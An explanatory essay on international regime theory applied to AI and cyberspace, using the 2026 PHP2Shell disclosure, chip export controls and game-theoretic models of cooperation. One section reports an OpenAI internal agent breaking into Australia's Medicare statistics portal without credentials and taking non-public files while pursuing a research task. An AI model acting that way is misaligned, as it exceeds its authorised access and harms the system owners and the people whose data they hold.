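# International institutions and regime design for governing AI and cyberspace

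## What international regimes are and what AI and cyber threats ask of them

States manage many shared affairs, from air travel to the radio spectrum, through treaties, standing organizations and regular meetings. Political scientists call the arrangement for each area an international regime. Governments began discussing rules for cyberspace at the United Nations in the late 1990s, and the first intergovernmental principles on artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2019. Scholars and officials disagree about how much regimes can achieve in either field, since private companies own most of the technology and the strongest states are rivals.

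### Regimes, organizations and the rest of the vocabulary

"Institution" is the broadest term, covering any lasting set of rules, written or unwritten, that shapes what states do and expect of one another. Diplomatic immunity is one example. Rulers spared foreign envoys from arrest for centuries before a 1961 treaty set out the modern terms.

A regime is an institution for one area of international relations. Most scholars start from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition in the journal *International Organization*: the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in a given area, whether or not anyone has spelled them out. Krasner defines principles as beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and duties, and rules are the specific instructions that follow from them. Decision-making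 procedures are the ways members make choices together.

Civil aviation has all of these. Its leading principle is that each state is sovereign over the air above its territory. One of its norms is that a state accepts the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences that another state has issued, provided they meet a common minimum. Its rules fill nineteen annexes and specify even the phrases that pilots and controllers use on the radio. Its procedure for new standards is that a council of elected states adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states object. A government that cannot or will not comply must report how its practice differs.

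This regime is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. To ratify is to give formal consent, usually some time after signing. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal, which has 193 member states. An international organization like ICAO is a standing body with members, organs and a secretariat. ICAO also produces soft law, meaning written commitments without legal force. Its "recommended practices" appear in the same annexes as the binding standards, but states need only try to follow them. A forum, such as the yearly G20 summit of large economies, is looser than an organization. It is a recurring meeting where states discuss or negotiate, and it has no power of its own to bind them.

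One reason to distinguish regimes from organizations is that a regime can work without an organization to run it, and an organization can keep its budget while its members agree on almost nothing. Another is the British scholar Susan Strange's objection, in the same 1982 collection, that "regime" was a woolly concept. If unwritten expectations count, an analyst can find a regime wherever states behave alike. The objection is hard to dismiss in cyberspace, where UN members have endorsed written norms of conduct but some still hack one another. Whether that amounts to a weak regime or none depends on how closely states must follow the norms for a regime to exist.

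### Two cases from 2026

Regimes matter most where states are interdependent, which means that events or decisions in one state harm others and that breaking the tie would also be damaging. A country can replace imported wine much more easily than it can replace the free software that its ministries and ports share with those of other countries.

PHP, a programming language used to assemble web pages on the server, is software of that sort. It runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is identifiable, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026). A team with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintains it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with an OpenAI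 model, found a critical flaw in PHP. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The press named the pair PHP2Shell.

When a PHP process runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up routine, sometimes with a data structure half built. The clean-up code treats the incomplete structure as valid, so an attacker who has sent the right web request can run commands on the server without logging in. Tom's Hardware reported that the maintainers had known of the underlying weakness for two years and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions.

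The people who found the flaws in PHP, its maintainers and the companies that package it planned to release the fix together at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, so that everyone could patch at once. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), a Japanese account of the PHP Foundation's own timeline, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October, and the PHP project brought the release forward by 24 hours. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, a supplier of secured software that had received the fix in confidence, shipped it more than six hours early. Attackers could then analyse the fix to find the flaws while most users still had nothing to install.

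Governments acted separately but took much the same steps. The European Union's computer emergency team and the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued similar guidance, as The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark* reported, and the EU team advised operators who could not patch at once to consider going offline. Finland suspended public online government services, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). Japan's Finance Ministry and the Port of Rotterdam also took sites down. Private actors decided, at least in part, which governments heard of the flaws in advance. OpenAI, which helped coordinate the repair, said it and its partners had approached several US government bodies and some international partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

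The attack did less damage than people had feared. About three weeks later there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* thought the threat was overblown, because attacking a live server is harder than staging a demonstration. The count of break-ins may be too low, however. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start*, one variant of the attack reads passwords from the server's memory and leaves no planted program to find, so the owner of an exposed machine cannot prove that nothing leaked. The same article describes an intruder who got into a US government-affiliated network through its firewall and went after every user's password.

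The other case occurred in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, here without the safeguards of the public versions) was looking for figures on public medical spending to answer a research question. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

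The delay angered the Australian government more than the intrusion did. Documents the government tabled in parliament in November, set out day by day in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. The company wrote to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it a day and a half later, and nine days passed before word reached the prime minister's office.

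Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took the complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set up a taskforce to find out, among other things, whether anyone committed an offence. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but such laws were written with human intruders in mind, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken, and that the taskforce will also consider whether the law suits a world with AI agents.

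Neither case clearly called for an international body. Volunteers, companies and national agencies got the PHP fix out within a day of the leak without a treaty requiring it. Some of the Australian failure was domestic. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day and that Albanese wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach. Yet in both cases a government's exposure depended on decisions it had no part in, such as Chainguard's release time or the design of an internal test at an American company. Better national defences would reduce that exposure, but they would not give Australia any say over the test.

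### Three tasks

States bring three tasks to international bodies, and a body that suits one of them may be useless for another.

The oldest task of international regimes is to help states restrain one another. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members amended the Chicago Convention to require states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A promise not to attack another country's power grid through its computers serves the same purpose, as would a limit on autonomous weapons. The possible offender in these cases is a government, so other governments need a way to learn what its armed forces or spies have done, and an offender has strong reasons to hide it.

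Regimes that police private actors differ in that each government promises to control somebody else. A state that registers an airliner is responsible to other states for its airworthiness. Cybercrime treaties likewise oblige members to make hacking a crime and to help each other's police. Governments need to make similar promises about AI developers. In the Medicare case, the server was in Australia, but the model belonged to a foreign company, OpenAI, which also employed the people who understood the test. OpenAI largely decided for itself when and how to report. Six days after the email to Services Australia, it released a framework for publishing such incidents, which puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. An agreement between states could set a deadline instead, but it would work only if the developer's home government were willing to enforce it.

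States also want to share benefits and capacity. ICAO has run a campaign since 2014 to help poorer members meet its safety standards, reasoning that a badly run airport endangers passengers from every country. A similar argument applies to security, as the PHP episode shows. At the time of the leak, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported, so their owners got no official fix. A country short of engineers stays exposed long after a patch comes out, and attackers can use its hijacked servers against others. In AI, states ask for computing power, models and training. Companies already meet some of this demand on their own terms. After the PHP release, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools for organizations with few resources.

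These tasks can work against each other. A model that helps a small state find security flaws in its own software will also help it find flaws in its neighbour's, so sharing such models widely makes restraint more important and harder to check. Governments also rank the tasks differently. A government without an AI industry may care more about access than about limits on systems it does not have, and it has little reason to join a body that offers only limits.

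### Why AI and cyberspace go together, and where they part

AI and cyberspace share infrastructure. Models run in data centres and reach their users over the internet, and a misbehaving agent acts through the same web pages and servers that a human hacker would use. Both are dual use, meaning that the same capability serves peaceful and hostile ends. The skill that found the PHP flaws for repair would have worked just as well for an attacker. Private ownership also links them. In October 2026 the people with the most influence over the safety of government websites worked for a small foundation and several companies. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, asked for a "new shared playbook" among maintainers, researchers, providers and governments, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the appeal.

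Conduct in both fields is also hard to see. Australia did not notice the intrusion into its portal until the intruder's maker reported it. In the PHP case, researchers at Palo Alto Networks attributed the most serious known break-ins to a Chinese-speaking attacker, but that does not establish whether a government was involved. Arms control developed around missiles and test explosions, which are large enough for satellites or seismographs to detect, whereas a training run or a stolen password leaves much less to observe.

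The two fields differ most in the number of actors. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, which takes warehouses full of specialized chips. A regime for frontier AI could in principle achieve much with only two governments and the companies they host. Cyber attackers are far more numerous and include criminals and amateurs as well as intelligence services. No agreement could include them all, so rules for cyberspace rely more on what each state does about attackers in its own territory. The contrast weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone with adequate hardware can then run a copy and change it.

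AI and cyber threats also differ in intention. Someone normally intends a cyber operation, and much of the diplomacy consists of establishing who. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the Medicare portal opened. A rule against hacking other states' systems does not obviously cover such a case, and a rule on the care developers must take when testing agents would have to come from somewhere else.

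### The main bodies

This work is currently spread across many bodies and texts. The table lists the main ones, with the year of founding, adoption or first meeting.

| Body or text | Year | Type | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union | 1865 | Organization | 194 states |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | 2001 | Treaty | About 80 states, in Europe and beyond |
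| UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace | 2015 | Soft law | All UN members |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 2017 | Forum | Parties to the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Soft law | OECD members and other adherents |
| AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park | 2023 | Forum | Governments and companies that the host invites |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Treaty | Open to European and other states, and to the EU |
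| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 2024 | Treaty | Open to all states |
| International network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Forum | Nine states and the EU at its launch |
| US–China government talks on AI | 2024 | Forum | Two states |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | Expert panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | Forum | All UN members |
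| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 2025 (proposed) | Organization | States that join |
| UN Global Mechanism on information and communication technologies | 2026 | Forum | All UN members |

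## Interdependence as a reason to cooperate and as a source of power

States set up bodies like those in the table because other states' choices affect them, but this exposure also gives those other states leverage. A government that depends on a foreign chip supplier would like rules that protect its supply, while the supplier's government may want to stay free to cut it off. International relations scholars have debated since the 1970s which of these effects is stronger, and the AI supply chain now provides evidence for both.

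### Sensitivity, vulnerability and complex interdependence

In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) made the vague term "interdependence" more precise by separating two kinds of exposure. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a state before it adjusts its policy, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms it afterwards. For example, two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a doubling of the price. If one can open its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no oil in the ground, the second is much more vulnerable.

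Vulnerability matters more for power than sensitivity does, because a state that would lose little by leaving a relationship can threaten to leave. Interdependence always places burdens on states, and they bargain over who bears them, so Keohane and Nye never claimed that it brings harmony.

Keohane and Nye argued that bargaining works differently under "complex interdependence", a relationship with three features. Societies are connected through many channels, so companies, regulators and scientists deal with each other directly as well as through foreign ministries. No issue is permanently at the top of the agenda, so security does not automatically take priority over trade or health. And governments do not use military force against each other over the matters in dispute. Under these conditions, a strong army is little help in a dispute over fisheries, and international organizations gain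 influence because they help set the agenda and give weak states a place to form coalitions.

Complex interdependence is an ideal type, a simplified extreme for comparison with real cases. Keohane wrote in 2009 that neither it nor the realist picture of armed rivals fully described world politics, and that different regions and issues fall at different points between the two. The Medicare breach was close to complex interdependence, since the prime minister dealt directly with a company and nobody considered using force. Competition between the United States and China over the most capable AI models is much closer to the realist picture, although companies are prominent there too.

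### Why self-interested states would want a regime

By the early 1980s, American dominance of the world economy seemed to be fading, and many scholars expected the trade and monetary regimes that the United States had built to fade with it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that these regimes could survive. He accepted that states are selfish and that no world government can enforce their promises, and he used ideas from economics to explain why such states would still devote resources to maintaining rules.

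One borrowed example is the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they offer less than a sound car is worth, and owners of sound cars refuse to sell. Trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make some of these trades possible, because buyers will pay more to a seller who would lose future business by cheating.

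The other example concerns a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot with a $10,000 filter, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to move its drying indoors. The economist Ronald Coase had pointed out that the two businesses will choose the cheaper remedy whatever the law is. If the laundry can sue, the factory pays for the filter. If it cannot, the laundry offers the factory something between $10,000 and $20,000 to install one. This would suggest that states, too, can simply strike deals and need no institutions.

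Coase's result, however, requires clear legal liability, perfect information and zero transaction costs, and world politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane therefore inverted the theorem, treating regimes as partial substitutes for the missing conditions. Regimes establish who owes what to whom, though less firmly than domestic law, and give members similar information. They also lower the transaction costs of legitimate bargains, since a meeting place, staff and basic rules already exist, and raise those of illegitimate ones. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, a discriminatory tariff counted as a violation, so it justified retaliation and damaged the offender's standing on other matters.

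None of this requires an enforcement authority. In the Medicare case, an agreed contact point and a reporting deadline would have shortened the delay, even without penalties.

Regimes can outlast the dominant state that founded them because maintaining one is easier than building another, and each new issue takes less effort to add than the last. Keohane (1982) had already argued in *The demand for international regimes* that states also want to keep a regime that gives them good information.

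Keohane warned that an institution that performs a useful function may have arisen for some other reason, and that states, unlike badly run firms, rarely disappear when they make poor choices. The existence of any body in the table is therefore weak evidence that it solves a problem. One has to show that governments founded it for that purpose and use it.

### The realist objection

Realists think that this theory leaves out the main reason why states hold back. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives the objection from five assumptions:

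1. The international system is anarchic, in the sense that no authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
4. The most basic aim of states is to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

Mearsheimer argues that none of these alone makes states aggressive, but that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to the rest. A state weighing an agreement must then ask who will gain more, because the other side could turn a larger gain into military strength. Institutionalists had concentrated on cheating, but a state might refuse a deal because it favours a rival, even if everyone is sure to honour it.

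Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave this point its standard form. A state's satisfaction with a deal, *U*, depends on its own gain, *V*, and its partner's gain, *W*:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

The coefficient *k* measures how much the state minds a gap in gains. In Grieco's theory it is always above zero, but it is larger towards an old enemy than towards an ally. If a deal is worth 5 to one state and 9 to the other, the first state values it at 3 when *k* is 0.5, and accepts. When *k* is 2, it values the deal at −3 and rejects it, although it would have gained in absolute terms. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists", a phrase that Lieshout (1992) highlights in *Neo-institutional realism*. They mainly want to stop others from getting ahead, which is a milder motive than the drive for maximum power that Mearsheimer attributes to states.

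Mearsheimer concludes that institutions largely mirror the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance between the two blocs kept the peace. Three studies support the claim that states care about relative gains. Krasner found that states negotiating over global communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Grieco reached a similar result for transatlantic agreements on trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno for American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These were dealings among allies, where one would expect rivalry to matter least. The cases also show the claim's limits, since the allies kept cooperating in many other areas. Mearsheimer grants that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation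 but does not rule it out.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) rejects the terms of the debate. The essay uses bargaining theory to argue that two states dividing a dollar can only gain at each other's expense, so all gains are relative. That is true once there is a dollar to divide, but it does not settle whether the states will cooperate to get it, and real negotiations involve both steps. Governments may agree that they want a common standard for testing AI models and still fight over whose standard it will be.

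### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, responded by asking why major governments spend money and prestige on institutions that have so little effect. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers dislike realism and deceive themselves. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with realism's premise that states calculate carefully. They also described NATO and the European Community as expanding, although Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO would probably fall apart and the European Community would weaken.

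Part of Keohane and Martin's answer on relative gains is that the problem varies. It is worse when attack is easier than defence, and it shrinks as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind several others that accept similar deals. They rely here on Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), which concluded that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among more than two.

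Disputes over how to divide the gains from cooperation can also make institutions more useful. When several agreements would each leave everyone better off, states may fail to settle on any of them because they prefer different ones. An institution can make one agreement the obvious choice. It can also publish information on who is gaining what, such as the military spending of alliance members, so that nobody has to assume the worst. This role for information extends the theory to security, where realists consider information vital.

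As evidence, Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution, which found that new treaty rules on the kinds of tanks ships could use had a dramatic effect on deliberate discharges at sea. They also cite Martin's work on sanctions, which found that Britain's European partners kept up sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982 partly because the European Community let them link the sanctions to a dispute over budget contributions. They admit that such effects are difficult to isolate, since institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same.

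The reply succeeds against the claim that institutions hardly matter, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation on frontier AI. Snidal's result supports cooperation when many states are involved, whereas the leading AI developers are concentrated in two rival states, where the realist argument is strongest. Many more states have something to offer and to lose in cyber defence. These theories alone therefore suggest that governments will share warnings about software flaws more readily than they will accept limits on their best AI models.

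### When the network itself becomes a weapon

Both sides of that debate treated economic ties mostly as links between pairs of states. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) examines the shape of the whole network. It argues that many global networks grow more concentrated over time, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected them to have several hubs and become more even. New users join the service that already has the most users because it is worth more to them, and central firms learn faster than the rest. Once everyone uses the same service, leaving makes sense only if the others leave too.

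SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted to replace slow, insecure telex traffic and did not intend to build an instrument of foreign policy.

A state with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. The state can also cut an adversary off from the hub, or threaten to, which they call the "chokepoint effect". After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European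 Union sanctions.

To gain power from a network hub, a state needs physical or legal control of it, alone or with partners, and domestic laws and agencies that let it act. The internet shows why the laws and agencies matter. American companies and cables let US intelligence use it as a panopticon, with an enormous view of other countries' traffic. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us". But the US government did not use the internet as a chokepoint, because it had no ready legal means of ordering those companies to shut whole countries out, and several administrations thought an open network served American interests better.

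Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes this power as a bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its position in a network, which is different from market size. Farrell and Newman write that "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." Bodies like SWIFT cut the costs of doing business, as Keohane said institutions would, and everybody came to depend on them for that reason. The savings by which functional theory explains cooperation therefore also create the dependence that gives some actors power over others.

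They also set limits to the argument. A market with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil, has no single point of control, and states outside a network are harder to pressure. The more often a hub state uses its position, the more reason others have to build networks that bypass it. The greatest danger to American power in this respect comes from allies, who control hubs of their own or could set up credible substitutes.

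### The AI supply chain as a test

AI computing is about as concentrated as the theory requires. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives the same shares but estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total. The figures are therefore rough, and they count machines by location, though the users may be elsewhere.

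The strongest chokepoints are further up the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States was using its legal authority over a hub, through an agency with long experience of export licensing. That authority did not cover everything, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their own chip-making equipment, and both did so in 2023. Farrell and Newman would expect this where control of the hubs is spread over several countries.

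A hub state will not always restrict access as much as it can, because its companies lose customers when it does. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it announced that it would allow sales of the stronger H200 for 25%. Supporters of the sales argued that refusing them would only speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

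Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Licensing would also give the US government a better view of who rents such chips, so one rule could produce both of Farrell and Newman's effects. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The estimate is hard to check, but it concerns what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability, the harm that remains after a company has tried its alternatives.

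China has a hub of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refined about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets. In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chips and some military AI case by case. The design closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips.

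Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Farrell and Newman had written that one way targets might respond was to turn networks back on more powerful adversaries, and China did so. But the truce also supports the older view that mutual vulnerability restrains states, since each side gave up a measure to be spared one. The truce owed little to any regime, as it was a temporary bargain between two leaders with no permanent body to interpret it.

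The United States also began to organize its partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition led by the State Department, with a declaration in Washington. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration with the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among those that signed in early 2026. The Netherlands, whose cooperation the United States needs on chip-making machines, attended the launch without signing.

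The coalition's stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies" along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Its declaration does not name China, though dependence on China for rare earths is an obvious example. Members agree to look for joint projects and investments, and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "countries of concern". These commitments are political, so no court can enforce them, and they set no quotas.

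A realist can read Pax Silica as an alliance against a rival, built by the strongest member around its own industry. An institutionalist can answer that even allies need a place to learn which members have spare refining capacity and which are about to invest. Both readings are plausible, and the declaration is too vague to show which is right. Members' conduct will be better evidence, especially whether any of them pays more for minerals from a partner when Chinese supplies are cheaper. China has invested heavily in domestic chips and proposed its own AI organization, WAICO.

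### Four expectations

The theories lead to four expectations that the record can support or contradict:

1. *States build bodies that cut information costs.* Keohane's theory implies that governments will create contact points, shared assessments and reporting channels, and will use them when something goes wrong. It would count against the theory if they founded such bodies and then bypassed them in a crisis.
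2. *Non-state actors shape outcomes.* If complex interdependence describes these fields, companies and experts will change what governments agree to and how the agreements work. If they only carry out decisions that governments have already made, it does not.
3. *Cooperation stays shallow where relative power is at stake.* Depth means how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A US–China agreement under which either side gave up an AI capability it wanted would be strong evidence against the realists, whereas a joint statement of principles would not.
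4. *Hub states use their hubs, and others build alternatives.* Export controls and the search for substitutes already support this one. Lasting restraint by a state that has both the hub and the legal means to exploit it would weaken the expectation, as would targets that stayed dependent when they could afford to leave.

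## Which AI and cyber problems are hard to cooperate on

How far states will bind themselves to an agreement depends partly on what each could gain by breaking it. A government that abandons the common system of internet names mostly harms its own citizens, but one that secretly leaves its hackers in a rival's power grid after promising to withdraw them gains an advantage. Political scientists distinguish such cases with simple games that list two choices for each of two states and what each combination of choices is worth to each state.

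### Coordination, collaboration and assurance

In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein (1990) argues that states need a regime only where choosing separately could leave them worse off than choosing together. One such case is a coordination problem, in which states gain by making matching choices and none gains by departing once they match. In the table, two states choose between technical standards A and B. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first and State 2's second.

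| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either match beats a mismatch, but State 1 would rather match on A and State 2 on B.

In a collaboration problem, all parties gain from mutual restraint, but each gains more by cheating while the others hold back. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells the story behind the name, in which a jailer offers two prisoners a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

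| | State 2 restrains | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other state restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state cheats. Both therefore cheat, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Lowering the reward for cheating alone from 5 to 2 produces an assurance problem.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 cheats |
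|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance problem, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and neither wants to cheat if it trusts the other to hold back. A nervous state may cheat anyway, because that guarantees it a payoff of at least 1. Stein uses extradition as an example. Some governments hand over fugitives on an informal understanding that other states will do the same, while others want a treaty first. The treaty only gives them confidence in each other, so Stein doubts that assurance problems call for a regime.

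Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that coordination problems respond differently from the prisoner's dilemma to repeated play, the number of players and differences in power, and so call for different institutions. Scholars had previously tended to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane added in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, published the same year, that cooperation depends on how much states value future dealings with each other and how many states are involved, as well as on payoffs.

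### Internet names and technical standards

The domain name system translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. A look-up starts with the root, a master list that points to the servers responsible for endings such as .com or .au. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the list, and twelve organizations run the servers that publish it.

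No treaty obliges network operators to use this root. They use it because everyone else does. An operator that switched to a different list could send its customers to the wrong sites or to none, so it would lose immediately even if nobody punished it. Stein calls this kind of regime self-enforcing. States have no reason to cheat secretly, since a state that leaves a common standard does so openly, accepting some loss, to push the others towards a different one.

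States still fight over who runs the domain name system. The US Commerce Department supervised the root by contract, while Russia, China and other governments wanted a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where every member state has a vote. In October 2016 the United States let the contract lapse and left oversight of ICANN to a mixed community of companies, engineers, governments and users. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's country domains, such as .ru, and ICANN refused. If it had agreed, other governments would have had reason to fear losing their own domains and to build a rival root. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 providing for a national naming system.

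A dispute over Wi-Fi is an example of open departure from a shared standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with the Chinese companies that held the encryption details. The United States protested, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China's market was large enough to make the threat serious, but incompatible equipment would have hurt Chinese buyers too.

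Stein describes two ways of settling such conflicts, using cars at a crossroads. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens always favours the same drivers, whereas a rule that the car on the right goes first gives everyone a turn. International standards often resemble the Cadillac rule, because the company or country that moves first sets the pattern. Radio frequencies worked this way for decades. States registered whatever was free, which suited everyone while there was room. As the spectrum filled, newer states risked getting no frequencies, and some preferred interference to being shut out. They demanded planned shares, which need policing, so scarcity turned a coordination problem into a collaboration problem.

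AI standards are at an earlier stage. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that ITU officials consider standards the most practical starting point for cooperation. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and agents. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn it into a working test system, and Western participants complain that their own executives hardly know what the ITU is. Whoever writes the tests influences which models buyers and regulators regard as safe.

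Such tests are less self-enforcing than internet names. A device with the wrong plug does not work, but two countries can test models differently and still trade. A developer can also adopt a safety standard in public and skip the expensive parts in private, which no one can do with a railway gauge. Rules on how AI agents identify themselves to websites are closer to true coordination, since an agent that other systems cannot recognize is of little use. The ITU began work on verifying agents' identity in July 2026.

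### How much detection restraint requires

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that this threat works only if states can tell cooperation from cheating. A short calculation shows how reliably they must do so.

Let *T* be the payoff from cheating while the other side restrains itself, *R* the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff when both cheat, where *T* > *R* > *P*. A state values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. In each round, the other side catches a cheater with probability *q*, and once it does, both cheat forever.

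Cheating for one round brings an extra *T* − *R*. Getting caught costs *R* − *P* in every later round. Those losses are worth δ(*R* − *P*) + δ²(*R* − *P*) + … today, which adds up to δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ). A state holds back if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* − *R*

Rearranging gives the minimum chance of detection:

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*) / [δ(*R* − *P*)]

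The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices.

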